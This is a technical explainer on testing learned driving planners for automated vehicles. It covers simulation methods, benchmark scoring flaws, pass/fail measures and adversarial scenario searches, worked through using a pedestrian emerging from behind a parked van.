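Gaming can be unintentional. An engineer who retrains the planner after each failed test and reruns the same tests will see the pass rate rise, partly because the planner has learned those cases. The team can guard against this by withholding some concrete scenarios from the people who train the planner, and by fixing the factors, intervals and weights before the first run.

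Changes to the ODD need the same scrutiny. If the team removes night driving from the van scenario, the number of combinations falls from 65,536 to 49,152, so each remaining test covers a larger share of them. This is a legitimate safety measure only if the vehicle can then no longer drive itself at night. Otherwise, the coverage figure leaves out conditions in which the vehicle can still drive itself.

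## Testing the planner in known scenarios

Under Clause 10 of ISO 21448, the developer evaluates the scenarios that the analysis has identified. For the parked van, these are the concrete scenarios in the test set, such as the 22 that cover every pair of values. The testers still have to decide where to run each test, what to measure and how often to repeat it.

### Where to run the tests

Log replay is the cheapest way to test a planner. It feeds recorded sensor data or object lists to the planner and compares each plan with what the human driver did. Because the data come from real streets, replay can show that the planner overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothing, or that a new version plans worse than the last one. But when replay is open-loop, the planner's output doesn't move the car, so every input comes from the human's position and small errors cannot accumulate. A planner that just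 continues the car's past motion also looks better than it is, because the recorded motion already includes the human's braking.

In some replay tests, the planner controls the vehicle while all other road users repeat their recorded motion. This can change how hard the test is. Suppose the recording car drove at 40 km/h and a pedestrian appeared 12 m ahead of it. A planner that drives at 34 km/h for the last 4.5 seconds is 7.5 m further back when the pedestrian appears, so it has 19.5 m in which to stop and passes an easier test than the tester intended. Recorded cars may also hit the planner's vehicle from behind if it brakes earlier than the human did.

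In closed-loop simulation, the vehicle moves after every step, and the simulator computes the planner's next input from the new position. The tester can make a pedestrian step out when the vehicle is 12 m away, whatever its speed. With reactive traffic, other road users also respond to the vehicle. Such tests can reveal that a planner drifts, copies its earlier motion, repeatedly brakes and releases, or forces its way into gaps. CARLA generates its camera images with computer graphics, so an end-to-end planner may fail only because the street looks artificial, or pass because the simulated pedestrian stands out too clearly.

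Neural sensor simulation produces more realistic images. Developers fit a three-dimensional model to a recorded street and render what the cameras would have captured from positions the recording car never occupied. Gaussian splatting, a common technique, represents the street as many soft-edged coloured blobs. Testers can use these simulations to check whether an end-to-end planner still detects a pedestrian at dusk after drifting towards the van. The images get worse as the vehicle leaves the recorded path, and the model has to fill in surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the far side of the van. A planner may therefore fail a run because the images were poor.

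In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the computer intended for the car runs the planner on simulated signals. This reveals delays, dropped frames and changes in behaviour after engineers compress the network to fit the computer. A car at 33 km/h that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 11.6 m. If that computer takes 0.1 s longer, the stopping distance grows to 12.5 m and the car hits a pedestrian who appears 12 m ahead.

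On a test track, the real vehicle brakes for a dummy that a machine pulls out from behind a van. The test includes tyre, brake and sensor effects that the simulator may have left out. However, testers can do only a few such runs, and a network may not respond to a dummy as it would to a person. The track is most valuable for checking the simulator.

### Why open-loop error misleads

The usual open-loop measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance between planned and recorded positions:

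ADE = (1/T) · Σ |planned position at t − recorded position at t|

where T is the number of time steps. The measure ignores direction. If the human driver stopped half a metre before the pedestrian, a plan that ends 1 m earlier and a plan that ends 1 m later have the same final error, but the second one hits the pedestrian. The measure also penalises a planner that brakes gently where the human braked late, although both are safe.

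*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reported a negative correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a large benchmark built from recorded driving. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat all the leading learned planners in closed loop.

Displacement error is no more useful for evaluating newer planners. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared seven planners and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop driving score (p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst driving score. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer could not use these errors to choose the better planner.

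### NAVSIM

NAVSIM is an attempt to keep real sensor data and still score what matters. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes how its first version works. The planner receives one recorded scene and outputs a four-second trajectory. A simple vehicle model follows that trajectory while the other road users replay their recorded motion, and a program checks the result. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the score as

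PDMS = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying within the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping enough time to collision, and C for comfort. Since NC and DAC multiply everything else, a plan that scores zero on either one scores zero overall. As *MORE* (2026) explains, NC counts only collisions that are the vehicle's fault under the benchmark's rules, and it penalises those with static objects more lightly.

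NAVSIM v2 adds terms for wrong-way driving, traffic lights and lane keeping, as well as a second stage. The benchmark's developers rendered follow-up scenes in advance, each from a position that the vehicle might reach. The planner plans again in these scenes, and those closest to the end of its first plan count most:

two-stage score = first score · Σ (weight of follow-up scene · score in that scene)

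If a planner scores 0.9 in the first stage and 0.8 and 0.4 in the follow-ups, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted follow-up average is 0.68 and the final score is 0.9 × 0.68 ≈ 0.61. According to *SV-WAM* (2026), the second stage tests error recovery and sensitivity to causal confusion without rendering a whole drive. This stage can show that a planner recovers badly from one deviation, but not what happens after fifty small ones. *Driving on Memory* (2026) notes that traffic in the second version is reactive.

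The second version also waives some penalties. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), the planner gets full marks for any term on which the recorded human scored zero. This is reasonable when the driver had to leave the lane to pass a broken-down lorry. But if the human drove past somebody with far too little time to spare, the planner can do the same without losing marks for it.

### Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive runs its 220 CARLA routes fully in closed loop, with 44 types of interactive scenario. Its success rate is the share of routes completed in time without a violation. Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight planners with scores on both benchmarks:

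| Planner | NAVSIM v1 score | NC | EP | Bench2Drive driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 29.8% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 31.4% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50.0% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 50.5% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42.4% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70.0% |
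| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60.0% |

The rank correlation between NAVSIM's overall score and the closed-loop driving score is 0.90, so NAVSIM predicts closed-loop results far better than displacement error does. Of its components, progress correlates best with the driving score (0.83), while collision avoidance correlates only weakly (0.45). The collision scores are so close that their ranking may mean little.

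SafeDrive has the best collision score but drops from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overcautious driving, which loses points for slowness and timeouts. This explanation is doubtful because the two planners that overtake SafeDrive, Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, made less progress than it did on NAVSIM. The comparison also uses Bench2Drive's own scoring rules, and *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that these report speed separately and leave it out of the driving score. SafeDrive may instead cope less well with consequences of its own actions that NAVSIM's four-second test is too short to show.

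Other recent results are similar to the best in the table. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a driving score of 86.97 and a success rate of 71.97%. *BLUE* (2026) describes Fail2Drive, a newer benchmark with 100 standard routes and 100 rare, difficult ones, which make it better suited to finding planners that have memorised a fixed response.

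### What a benchmark score leaves out

*Driving on Registers* (2026) presents a planner that "nears human-level performance" on NAVSIM v1, meaning that its four-second plans score almost as high as the recorded human trajectories. This score does not measure how often the planner would injure someone. An NC (no at-fault collision) score of 98.5 still implies an at-fault collision in at least 15 of every 1,000 plans. That figure is not a crash rate for driving on the road, because NAVSIM selects difficult scenes and the planner cannot revise its plan during the four seconds.

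A planner can get a high driving score on Bench2Drive despite serious failures. Hitting a pedestrian only halves the score for that route, so a planner that completed all 220 routes, hit a pedestrian on 11 of them and made no other mistake would score 97.5. That is higher than the 97.02 scored by PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert that PlanT 2.0 learned from.

Bench2Drive's routes are also only about 150 m long, so the whole benchmark covers about 33 km of driving, whereas the acceptance criterion for the van allows one case of braking too little per 200,000 km. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning* also notes that the training data includes one of the test towns, which makes the benchmark a weak test of driving in unfamiliar places.

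A planner's score also depends on the benchmark's rules. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under CARLA's own rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly rewards standing still. Across eight planners, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the vehicle spent stationary, and a corrected version of the score reduced the correlation to 0.06. Benchmarks are useful for comparing designs and spotting regressions, but a safety case needs results for the scenarios and limits in the developer's own specification.

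### Measures for pass or fail

Time to collision (TTC) is the time two road users have left before they collide if neither changes speed or direction. It equals the gap between them divided by their closing speed. If a pedestrian steps into the path of a vehicle 12 m away travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the TTC is 12 / 11.1 = 1.1 s.

Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just avoid the collision. For a stationary obstacle, or a pedestrian who remains in the vehicle's path, it is

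a_req = v² / (2 · gap)

At 40 km/h and a gap of 12 m, the required deceleration is 5.1 m/s², which is within the 6 m/s² available. But the gap shrinks to 6.4 m while the planner reacts, which raises the required deceleration to 9.6 m/s². Testers should therefore calculate the required deceleration when braking begins.

Post-encroachment time (PET) applies when two road users' paths cross. It is the time between the first road user leaving the crossing area and the second entering it. A PET of zero means they only just missed each other.

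Each measure needs a limit that suits the scenario. A minimum TTC of 1 s might be sensible for following another car, but a correct emergency stop would fail it. The vehicle that approaches at 33 km/h and stops 0.4 m before the pedestrian has a TTC below 0.4 s just before it stops.

PET can produce the opposite error. Suppose the pedestrian appears 12 m ahead, 1 m to the side of the vehicle's path, and pauses for 3 s before walking on at 1.5 m/s. The planner drives past at a constant 40 km/h. A vehicle 4.5 m long clears the crossing point after 1.5 s, and the pedestrian reaches its path after 3.7 s. The PET is 2.2 s, well above a minimum of 1.5 s. But the vehicle could not have stopped in time if the pedestrian had kept walking, so the planner passes only because the pedestrian paused. Checking the approach speed separately catches this hazardous behaviour even when there is no near miss.

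### How often to repeat a run

Some planners generate their trajectory from random noise, so the same concrete scenario can end well in one run and badly in the next. If the planner fails with probability p, it passes n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p, a tester who sees no failures needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure probability to rule out | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
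|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

The acceptance criterion determines which row applies. If pedestrians emerge beside parked vehicles once per 1,000 km and the planner is allowed to brake too little at most once per 200,000 km, it can fail in at most 0.5% of these encounters on average. Running each of the 22 pairwise tests 598 times takes 13,156 runs, or about 110 hours on one simulator at 30 seconds a run, which is practical in simulation but not on a track. Because the 0.5% is an average, the developer could accept a higher rate in a very rare scenario if the planner does better in the common ones.

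Each run needs a different random seed (the number that initializes the random number generator), or the simulator will repeat the same run. The tester also has to set the number of runs, n, and the number of failures allowed before testing starts. Otherwise, a tester who keeps adding runs until the failure rate looks acceptable can eventually pass a bad planner by chance.

If both the planner and the simulator are deterministic, repeating a scenario gives the same result, so it is better to vary it slightly, for instance by placing the pedestrian at 11.8 m or 12.1 m. Chance also affects benchmark rankings. If the 220 routes of Bench2Drive were a random sample of such routes, a success rate of 70% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the difference between 70.0% and 72.0% is very weak evidence that one planner is better.

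### Comparing simulated runs with real ones

Passing a scenario in simulation is evidence about the real car only if the simulator reproduces the factors that decided the outcome. Engineers check this by running the same concrete scenario on a track and in the simulator. They measure the real vehicle's speed and the test dummy's movement on the track, enter them in the simulator, and compare reaction time, braking and stopping distance between the two runs. The best-practice document from IAMTS, an international alliance for mobility testing, recommends validating simulation against physical baselines.

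Checking the simulator's components before testing the whole helps because two errors can cancel out. A simulator that renders the pedestrian too clearly and models the brakes as too weak may get the stopping distance right at 12 m but wrong at 18 m. For an end-to-end planner, engineers can also render a scene for which they have a real camera image, feed both images to the network and compare the trajectories, since images that look identical to a person may still lead to different plans.

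Simulated and real stopping distances can correlate perfectly even if every simulated stop is 1 m too short, and such a simulator will pass vehicles that hit the pedestrian. The developer therefore needs to know the size of the error, not only the correlation, and include it in the pass limit. If real stopping distances in the track tests exceed simulated ones by up to 0.7 m, the simulated vehicle has to stop at least 0.7 m before the pedestrian, which lowers the highest acceptable approach speed from about 34 km/h to about 32 km/h.

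False passes matter more than false failures, and they are hard to rule out with few track tests. If engineers repeat 20 randomly chosen simulated passes on the track and all 20 pass, up to 14% of the simulated passes could still be false, at 95% confidence. The comparison also holds only for conditions like those on the track. A simulator that matches reality in dry daylight may model headlights on a wet road inaccurately.

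### Errors in simulated road users

A track test with a dummy says little about whether simulated people behave like real ones. Many simulators, including nuPlan's reactive version and NAVSIM v2, move other cars with the intelligent driver model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its own speed v and the gap s to the car ahead:

a = a_max · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a_max·b))

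Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, s* the desired gap, s₀ the gap at standstill, T a time gap, Δv the closing speed, and b a comfortable deceleration. The car speeds up on an empty road and slows as the gap shrinks.

Drivers simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) react instantly. With a minimum gap of s₀ = 2 m and a time headway of T = 1.5 s, an IDM driver following steadily at 40 km/h stays at least 18.7 m behind the car ahead. A real driver might be 8 m behind and take 0.92 s to react, and would need a gap of 10.2 m to avoid a collision if both cars braked equally hard. A planner that brakes sharply for no reason may therefore never cause a rear-end collision in simulation, though it would on a real street.

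The traffic model can also favour certain planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reported that an IDM planner achieved the highest closed-loop scores, but cautioned that it may have had an unfair advantage because the surrounding traffic used a similar model. This weakens the 2023 finding that an old rule-based planner drove better than learned ones, but does not affect the finding that open-loop scores are misleading. A planner trained by self-play could gain a similar advantage when tested against copies of itself.

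Simulated pedestrians cause the largest bias in the van example. Suppose the planner fails to brake in 100 encounters. If half the simulated pedestrians notice the car and stop at the edge of the van, the tester counts 50 collisions, but if only one in ten real pedestrians would stop, the true number would be 90. The tester can avoid this bias by judging the planner against pedestrians who ignore the car, and using recorded behaviour only to estimate how many failures would end in injury. Programs that deliberately steer traffic towards a collision are used instead to search for unknown scenarios.

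### What the UN regulation requires of virtual testing

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved rules for automated driving systems as a UN Regulation and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". A notification of the UN Regulation, dated 30 July, gives the contracting parties six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027, rather than in about a month as the article had expected.

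Elliot London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, summarised what the draft global regulation requires of simulation. According to London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, a manufacturer has to

- describe its simulation toolchain and state the scope in which it applies, with its limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty;
- document estimates of numerical error;
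- review the results of validation tests and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results.

The draft sets no minimum level of realism but requires the quality of the simulation to be proportionate to the risk. London, whose company sells highly accurate simulation, concludes that important safety decisions call for the most accurate simulation available. For the van, a simple simulator with a well-measured braking error may provide better evidence than a visually realistic one with an unmeasured error.

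Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation, says that authorities would assess whether the test environments are suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that the credibility requirements also cover track and road tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, would let an authority run its own confirmatory tests virtually, provided they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. Under this guidance, other road users in the tests should also represent a sufficiently broad range of real behaviour.

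However, the rules don't require a particular score. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the record of the proposal, a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring. The manufacturer must therefore choose and defend the limits for a scenario such as the parked van.

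### Verdicts for the parked van

The table shows the limits applied to four simulated runs in which the pedestrian appears 12 m ahead. In all four, the planner brakes at 6 m/s² after reacting. The 0.7 m margin allows for the simulator's error.

| Pass limit | 40 km/h, reacts in 0.5 s | 33 km/h, reacts in 0.8 s | 33 km/h, reacts in 0.5 s | 32 km/h, reacts in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed when the pedestrian appears: 34 km/h or less | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
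| Braking begins within 0.5 s | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Required deceleration when braking begins: 6 m/s² or less | 9.6: fail | 9.0: fail | 5.7: pass | 5.2: pass |
| Stops at least 0.7 m before the pedestrian | Hits at 24 km/h: fail | Hits at 19 km/h: fail | 0.4 m: fail | 1.0 m: pass |
| Verdict | Fail: approach too fast | Fail: reaction too slow | Not shown to be safe: reduce the speed or test on the track | Pass for this run; if the planner's output is random, all 598 runs must pass |

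## Searching for unknown unsafe scenarios

Clause 11 of ISO 21448 deals with scenarios nobody has listed, such as a person backing out from behind a parked van. To find them in simulation, testers use a search program that chooses the details of each scenario based on earlier results, to get closer to a failure. In real traffic, they expose the planner to whatever occurs and examine the moments when its plans look wrong.

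*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any scenario in which the system violates its specification, most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable such scenario, and failure probability estimation estimates how often failures occur. Most search methods look for individual failures and do not give a failure rate.

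### Falsification as optimisation

Falsification starts from a requirement in temporal logic and the margin by which each run keeps or breaks it, called robustness. For the rule that the vehicle must always stay at least 0.7 m from the pedestrian, it is

ρ = min over t of (gap(t) − 0.7 m)

A vehicle that stops 1.0 m short has a robustness ρ of 0.3 m, and a negative ρ means failure. The program runs some scenarios, proposes new ones similar to those with the lowest ρ, and repeats until ρ falls below zero or the budget runs out.

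*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that robustness is usually neither smooth nor convex, so its slope can jump and it can have several separate low points. Testers therefore prefer methods that need no derivatives. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists genetic algorithms, tree search and cross-entropy optimisation among them. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenarios, keeps the worst ones, fits a probability distribution to them and draws the next batch from that distribution.

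A learned planner's safety margin can have several separate low points, and a search that follows decreasing margins can miss some of them. For example, a planner can stop in time for a pedestrian 12 m or 18 m ahead but hit one at 15 m. A search that starts at 12 m finds smaller margins at shorter distances, so it moves towards 10 m and may never try 15 m. Restarting the search from several points reduces this risk.

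### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem. The learning agent controls the surroundings of the vehicle and earns its reward by causing a failure. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour, about 40 km/h. At every time step, the agent chose each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The reward was

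- 0 if the car hit a pedestrian;
- −10,000 − 1,000 · (distance between car and pedestrian) if the run ended without a collision;
- −log(1 + M) at every other step.

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an action is compared with the normal variation in a model of pedestrians and sensors. If a run ends with the pedestrian 2 m away, the final penalty is 12,000. If it ends in a collision after 50 steps, the total penalty is only about 35 when every action has M = 1, and about 69 when every action has M = 3. The agent therefore learns first to cause collisions, and then to cause them with behaviour as ordinary as possible.

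Koren and colleagues tested a simple driver model that ignored anyone not yet in the road, and the agent found collisions that depended on this flaw. Their solver had to be rerun for every starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed that restriction. This matters for the van because both the distance and the approach speed vary.

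*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares AST with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS generates sequences of sensor errors with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples step by step. It runs the sequences in the simulator, retrains the model on the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, and repeats. Because DiFS learns a whole distribution, it can produce several kinds of failure, whereas AST tends to settle on one.

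### Searching with a copy of the planner

An end-to-end planner makes all this expensive because every trial needs new camera images. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, report 1.4 GPU-hours to render one 5.4-second scene, and estimate that a search with the real planner would take about 4,300 GPU-hours. They search with a surrogate instead, a cheaper stand-in for the planner:

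1. They copy the part of the network that computes the trajectory and freeze its weights. A small added network converts the true positions of road users into the internal features that this part expects.
2. They take a recorded scene and adjust one other vehicle's acceleration and steering so that it meets the path the surrogate plans. The surrogate is differentiable, so the program can calculate which adjustment brings a collision closer.
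3. They sort the results into a 5 × 5 grid by approach angle and timing, and keep the closest encounter in each cell. This prevents the search from returning the same manoeuvre every time. Each recorded scene finally contributes its single closest encounter.
4. They discard scenes in which no safe escape exists, render the rest, and show them to the real planner.

Seyam and colleagues justify using true positions by analyzing collisions in a closed-loop benchmark, where the planner DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions. However, the surrogate cannot reveal perception failures, such as the camera network missing a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. It also missed about half of the real planners' collisions on recorded data, and roughly 60 to 67% of the collisions it predicted were real.

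### Learned adversarial traffic

Other methods train the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations. The best-known early result is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., *Nature*, 2023). Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the agent nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful states from the training data and connected the critical ones. They then tested a real automated vehicle on test tracks among simulated cars, and reported that evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with normal traffic.

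Newer work starts from diffusion models trained on recorded traffic. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), Pal, Kumar and colleagues use one to control a single adversarial car in nuPlan's closed-loop simulation. Without interference, the model generates ordinary driving. At each step in which it removes noise, the program also pushes the car's trajectory towards a lower "energy", a score that the tester defines. For a cut-in, the energy is

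E = (1/T) · Σ (sideways distance from the centre of the tested vehicle's lane)²

where T is the number of time steps. Lowering E moves the car into the lane, while the model keeps the movement close to what real drivers do. A second energy term makes the car brake, and the tester can combine the two. The car responds to the planner as the simulation proceeds, so nobody scripts the collision. The same method could guide a pedestrian out from behind the van, given a model trained on enough recordings of pedestrians. Pal and colleagues guided only vehicles.

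### Scenarios written by language models

The methods above vary quantities that an engineer has chosen. Language models can suggest situations in words, which may include things that no parameter represents. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a search loop built around two small language models running on a laptop. One model reads descriptions of the system, its surroundings and its requirements, and writes scenarios as structured text. The other criticises each scenario, and the first revises it. A simulator then runs the revised scenario 50 times. If the robot under test completes at most 45 runs, has more than 24 collisions, or reaches fewer than three quarters of its targets on average, the program prompts for similar scenarios. Otherwise, it gives the model a list of recent scenarios and prompts for a different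 one.

The system under test was a mobile robot with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It had to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without touching obstacles. The loop of writing, criticising, simulating and revising would work with a driving simulator too. However, the results provide little evidence about road vehicles, because only the robot moved. A scenario for the van has to specify when the pedestrian steps out, how fast they walk and how they respond to the car, but the scenario format has no fields for movement. Hodge and colleagues list moving obstacles as future work.

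### What the searches found

The table gives the main results of the 2026 experiments.

| Search | Planner tested | Budget | Failures found | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST (Warner and colleagues) | Commercial truck planner, not learned | 1,000 training runs, then 300 test runs | Collisions in 94.6% of test runs | None in 2,000 random runs |
| DiFS (Warner and colleagues) | The same | The same | 9 collisions in 300 test runs | The same |
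| Surrogate (Seyam and colleagues) | SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, end-to-end | About 100 GPU-hours per planner, including 70 for rendering | Collisions in 32 and 26 of 50 scenes | No random search |
| Guided diffusion (Pal and colleagues) | Two learned diffusion planners | 25 scenes chosen by hand | At-fault collision rates of 23% and 26% | 4% for both without an adversary |
| Language models (Hodge and colleagues) | Mobile robot's learned policy | 512 scenarios, 50 runs each | Fewer completed runs than with random layouts | About 80% of runs completed with random layouts |

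The truck result is the clearest evidence that a directed search can find failures that random testing misses. The truck's planner uses a hierarchy of rules and numerical optimisation, so the result does not show how many failures a learned planner would have. AST had a high success rate, but the average log-probability of its failures under the sensor-error model was −2,870, against −1,491 for DiFS, so it mostly found collisions that required very improbable errors.

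Seyam and colleagues did not test randomly chosen manoeuvres, so it is hard to say how much the search itself contributed. On ordinary recorded data, the two planners' plans led to a collision within three seconds in only 1.6% and 1.3% of samples, but those samples contained no adversary and used real images. The difference between the planners' failures is more convincing. DiffusionDrive failed mostly when vehicles cut in, while SparseDrive also failed against oncoming and suddenly braking vehicles. A developer therefore cannot use a search on one planner as evidence about another, and should repeat the search after retraining.

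In Pal and colleagues' experiment, the planner that scored higher in normal traffic lost more under attack. Its score fell from 84.65 to 53.96, while the other's fell from 80.49 to 67.29. Neither planner tried to steer around the adversary in the cut-in and braking scenarios. The collision rates were 23% and 26%, but the difference is not meaningful because, with 25 scenes, each rate represents only about six collisions.

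The robot comparison was less fair than it looks because the language model usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, whereas the random layouts had 1–10 or 5–10 obstacles and 1–20 tiles. Random layouts with the maximum numbers might have been just as difficult. The policy also failed one run in five in random rooms, so finding its weaknesses did not require a sophisticated search.

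### How searches go wrong

A search program rewarded for any collision will find the ones that are easiest to cause. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that standard adaptive stress testing mostly produced collisions for which the car was not to blame, such as a pedestrian walking into its side. They changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had broken the rules of responsibility-sensitive safety for a minimum share of the run. In most of the resulting failures, the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the time steps.

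This remedy can discard the failure that matters in the van scenario. Corso and colleagues note that, under the rules, an action is improper only when a collision is already imminent. A car that passes the van too fast therefore breaks no rule until the pedestrian appears, when it can no longer stop. It is better to check whether the car could have avoided the collision, provided the check starts early enough. Seyam and colleagues reject a scene if no trajectory can clear the other vehicle by 4 m after a one-second reaction delay, which removed 15% of their scenes. Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine DiFS collisions as unavoidable because avoiding them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s². But the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 s before impact on average, so a planner that had braked earlier might have avoided some of them.

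Searches also produce behaviour that no real person would show. AST discourages this by penalising improbable actions, and diffusion models do so by learning from recorded traffic. *Dynasto* (2026), which trains an adversarial car on a simulated two-lane highway, gives the full reward only for failures that pass a validity check. Pal and colleagues measured how far the adversary's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) departed from normal driving, and found values similar to those of an earlier method. A filter based on normal behaviour may also reject real but unusual behaviour, such as a person pulling a trolley backwards into the road. It is safer to let the program remove only physically impossible cases and have people judge the rest.

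Searches also often return the same failure many times. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) calls this the main drawback of falsification. Corso and colleagues countered it by adding a reward for the average distance between the paths in a new failure and those in earlier ones. Seyam and colleagues' grid serves the same purpose, but both methods depend on what the tester counts as different. For example, two cut-ins at different angles fall into different grid cells even if the planner fails for the same reason.

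Finally, a search can exploit errors in the simulator. If the simulator does not check for contact between pedestrians and parked vehicles, for instance, the search may send a pedestrian through the corner of the van. Language models can also break the scenario's rules. Some of Hodge and colleagues' scenarios had more than 10 obstacles, although the instructions forbade it. The tester should check every scenario against fixed limits before running it, then repeat the failures with smaller time steps and, if possible, in a second simulator. If a failure disappears, the tester should find out why before anyone changes the planner.

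### A search at the parked van

Suppose the developer has lowered the approach speed beside parked vehicles to 32 km/h, and the planner passes all its known tests. The next search could look like this.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Fixed conditions | Daylight, dry road, parked van; the pedestrian starts 1 m to the side of the vehicle's path |
| Distance at which the pedestrian appears | 6 to 24 m |
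| Pedestrian's speed | 1 to 3 m/s |
| Angle between the way the pedestrian faces and the way they move | 0° to 180° |
| Error in the reported position | Up to 0.3 m |
| Objective | Make ρ, the smallest gap minus 0.7 m, as low as possible |
| Budget | 2,000 runs of 30 seconds, about 17 hours on one simulator |

The original eight factors did not include the angle. The engineer doesn't need to suspect that walking backwards is dangerous, but somebody has to let the angle vary.

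The search first finds collisions at 6 m. These provide no information about the planner, because a vehicle at 32 km/h needs 11.0 m to stop even if it reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². The tester therefore reruns each failure with a simple reference controller that has this reaction time and braking rate. If the reference controller also breaks the 0.7 m limit, the search discards the failure. The developer still records these cases because they count towards the overall rate of harm.

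With this filter, the search begins to find failures at longer distances. Here are three invented results for a pedestrian who appears 15 m ahead and moves at 1.2 m/s:

- Facing the direction of movement: the planner reacts in 0.5 s and stops 4.0 m short.
- Facing sideways, at 90°: it reacts in 0.8 s and stops 1.3 m short.
- Walking backwards, at 180°: it reacts in 1.2 s and hits the pedestrian at about 19 km/h.

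The program finds the backward walker by moving toward scenarios with a smaller margin. Suppose the full search produces 140 failures. The reference controller also fails in 60 of them, and in another 20 the person runs backwards faster than the tester considers possible. In 52 of the remaining 60, the angle is above 120°.

The clustering of those 52 failures suggests a common cause but doesn't prove one. The tester repeats them with the pedestrian turned to face the direction of movement and everything else unchanged. If the planner now brakes in time, the failures depended on which way the pedestrian faced. Perhaps the planner uses facing direction to predict where people will go, and treats a person backing into the road as someone returning to the pavement. The tester then varies the angle, the distance and the parked vehicle to find the range of conditions in which the planner fails.

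The result is a new entry in the worksheet: "A pedestrian enters the lane from behind a parked vehicle while facing more than 120° away from the direction of movement, for example when pulling a trolley." The run at 15 m becomes a concrete test for this entry. The scenario has moved from area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to area 2 (known and hazardous), so the developer must now address it under clause 8. The eight failures outside the cluster stay on file because any of them may be the first example of another condition.

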